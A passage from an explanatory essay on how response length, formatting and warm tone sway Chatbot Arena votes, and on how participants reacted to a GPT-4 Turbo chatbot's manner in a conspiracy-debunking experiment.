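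Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two in 2024. The usual ranking gives each model a strength, and the difference in strength between two models predicts which will win. They added terms for style:

chance that A beats B = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + weight × difference in style)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50 per cent. The length difference is the gap between the lengths of the two answers divided by their combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. By this measure, the average replies in the vaccine trial, at 151 and 48 words, have a large difference of about 0.52.

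Length mattered most, and layout (headings, bold type and lists) came second but mattered much less. Once Li and colleagues adjusted for both, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues also examined emojis and tone. They used another language model to sort each chatbot's replies by tone, from "very negative" to "very positive".

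| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold type | 0.014 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |

Voters favoured friendly replies but did not favour emojis, which agrees with the weak evidence for emojis in the experiments. A very positive tone carried about as much weight as headings and far less than length. The raw results suggest a larger effect, with very positive replies beating neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, but they do not adjust for which model wrote the reply or how long it was. When Chen and colleagues dropped the formatting features from the analysis, the weight of a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042. About a third of the apparent preference for cheerfulness therefore seems to come from cheerful models writing longer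 or tidier answers.

The analysis also found that very negative replies beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them.

Both analyses are observational. A long answer may win because it explains more, and a friendly model may also be better in ways the analysis can't detect. The votes also mostly record first impressions, since about 70 per cent are the first vote of a session, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth's advantage was largest in the first conversation, so the votes probably overstate how much regular users value it.

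These results matter for every experiment that compares a conversational chatbot with a model's default style. Developers typically train language models on people's preferences between single answers. These preferences favor length, layout and a friendly manner, which may be why models are already warm by default. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and put the typical 2025 model at a dose of about 0.3, not far below the 0.5 that people liked best. Instructing a model to be warmer could overshoot that point, while instructing it to be brief removes length, the feature that voters rewarded most.

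The default has also become more relationship-seeking, with new models gaining almost a point a year on the researchers' ten-point scale. A result of "no better than the default" can therefore mean something different for a 2023 model and a 2025 one, even if the instructions are identical.

### What people wrote back to a debunking chatbot

Transcripts can show how people react to a chatbot's manner during a conversation, which votes and ratings do not. The largest public set comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), the original experiment with the debunking chatbot. In it, 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories talked with GPT-4 Turbo. The conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later.

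In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own rereading of those transcripts. The prompt instructed the model to persuade, let people reflect on their beliefs and use simple language, but didn't mention warmth or counselling. The chatbot still often used the techniques of motivational interviewing, the counselling style on which researchers also scored the vaccine chatbots. This is further evidence that a model's default style isn't neutral.

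Some participants reacted badly to the chatbot's manner. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it believed anything in writing. Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, meaning that people attribute an unflattering human trait, such as gullibility, to the machine and use it as a reason to trust the machine less and dismiss its argument.

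Others had the opposite complaint. One wrote "I can't argue with a computer", and another was sick of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". A warmer tone might have helped with this second group but irritated the first even more. It probably wouldn't have persuaded a participant who distrusted official government sources. Wardle and colleagues list that complaint with the others, but it is about evidence, not manner.

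Resistance was especially important among the people most invested in a conspiracy theory, so the complaints may reflect the strength of their beliefs as much as the chatbot's style. People who want to reject an argument often find fault with the person or machine making it. Since every participant talked to a chatbot with the same prompt, we can't tell from the transcripts whether a plainer manner would have provoked less resistance.

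In an interview carried by To Vima, a Greek newspaper, David Rand, one of the researchers behind the debunking chatbot, described later experiments, not yet written up, in which the chatbot was affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well, and the condescending one was somewhat less effective. Condescension made the chatbot less effective only when people knew they were talking to an AI, and made no difference when the researchers told them they were talking to an expert. A public chatbot that identifies itself as an AI may therefore be less persuasive if it is rude, but no more persuasive if it flatters people.
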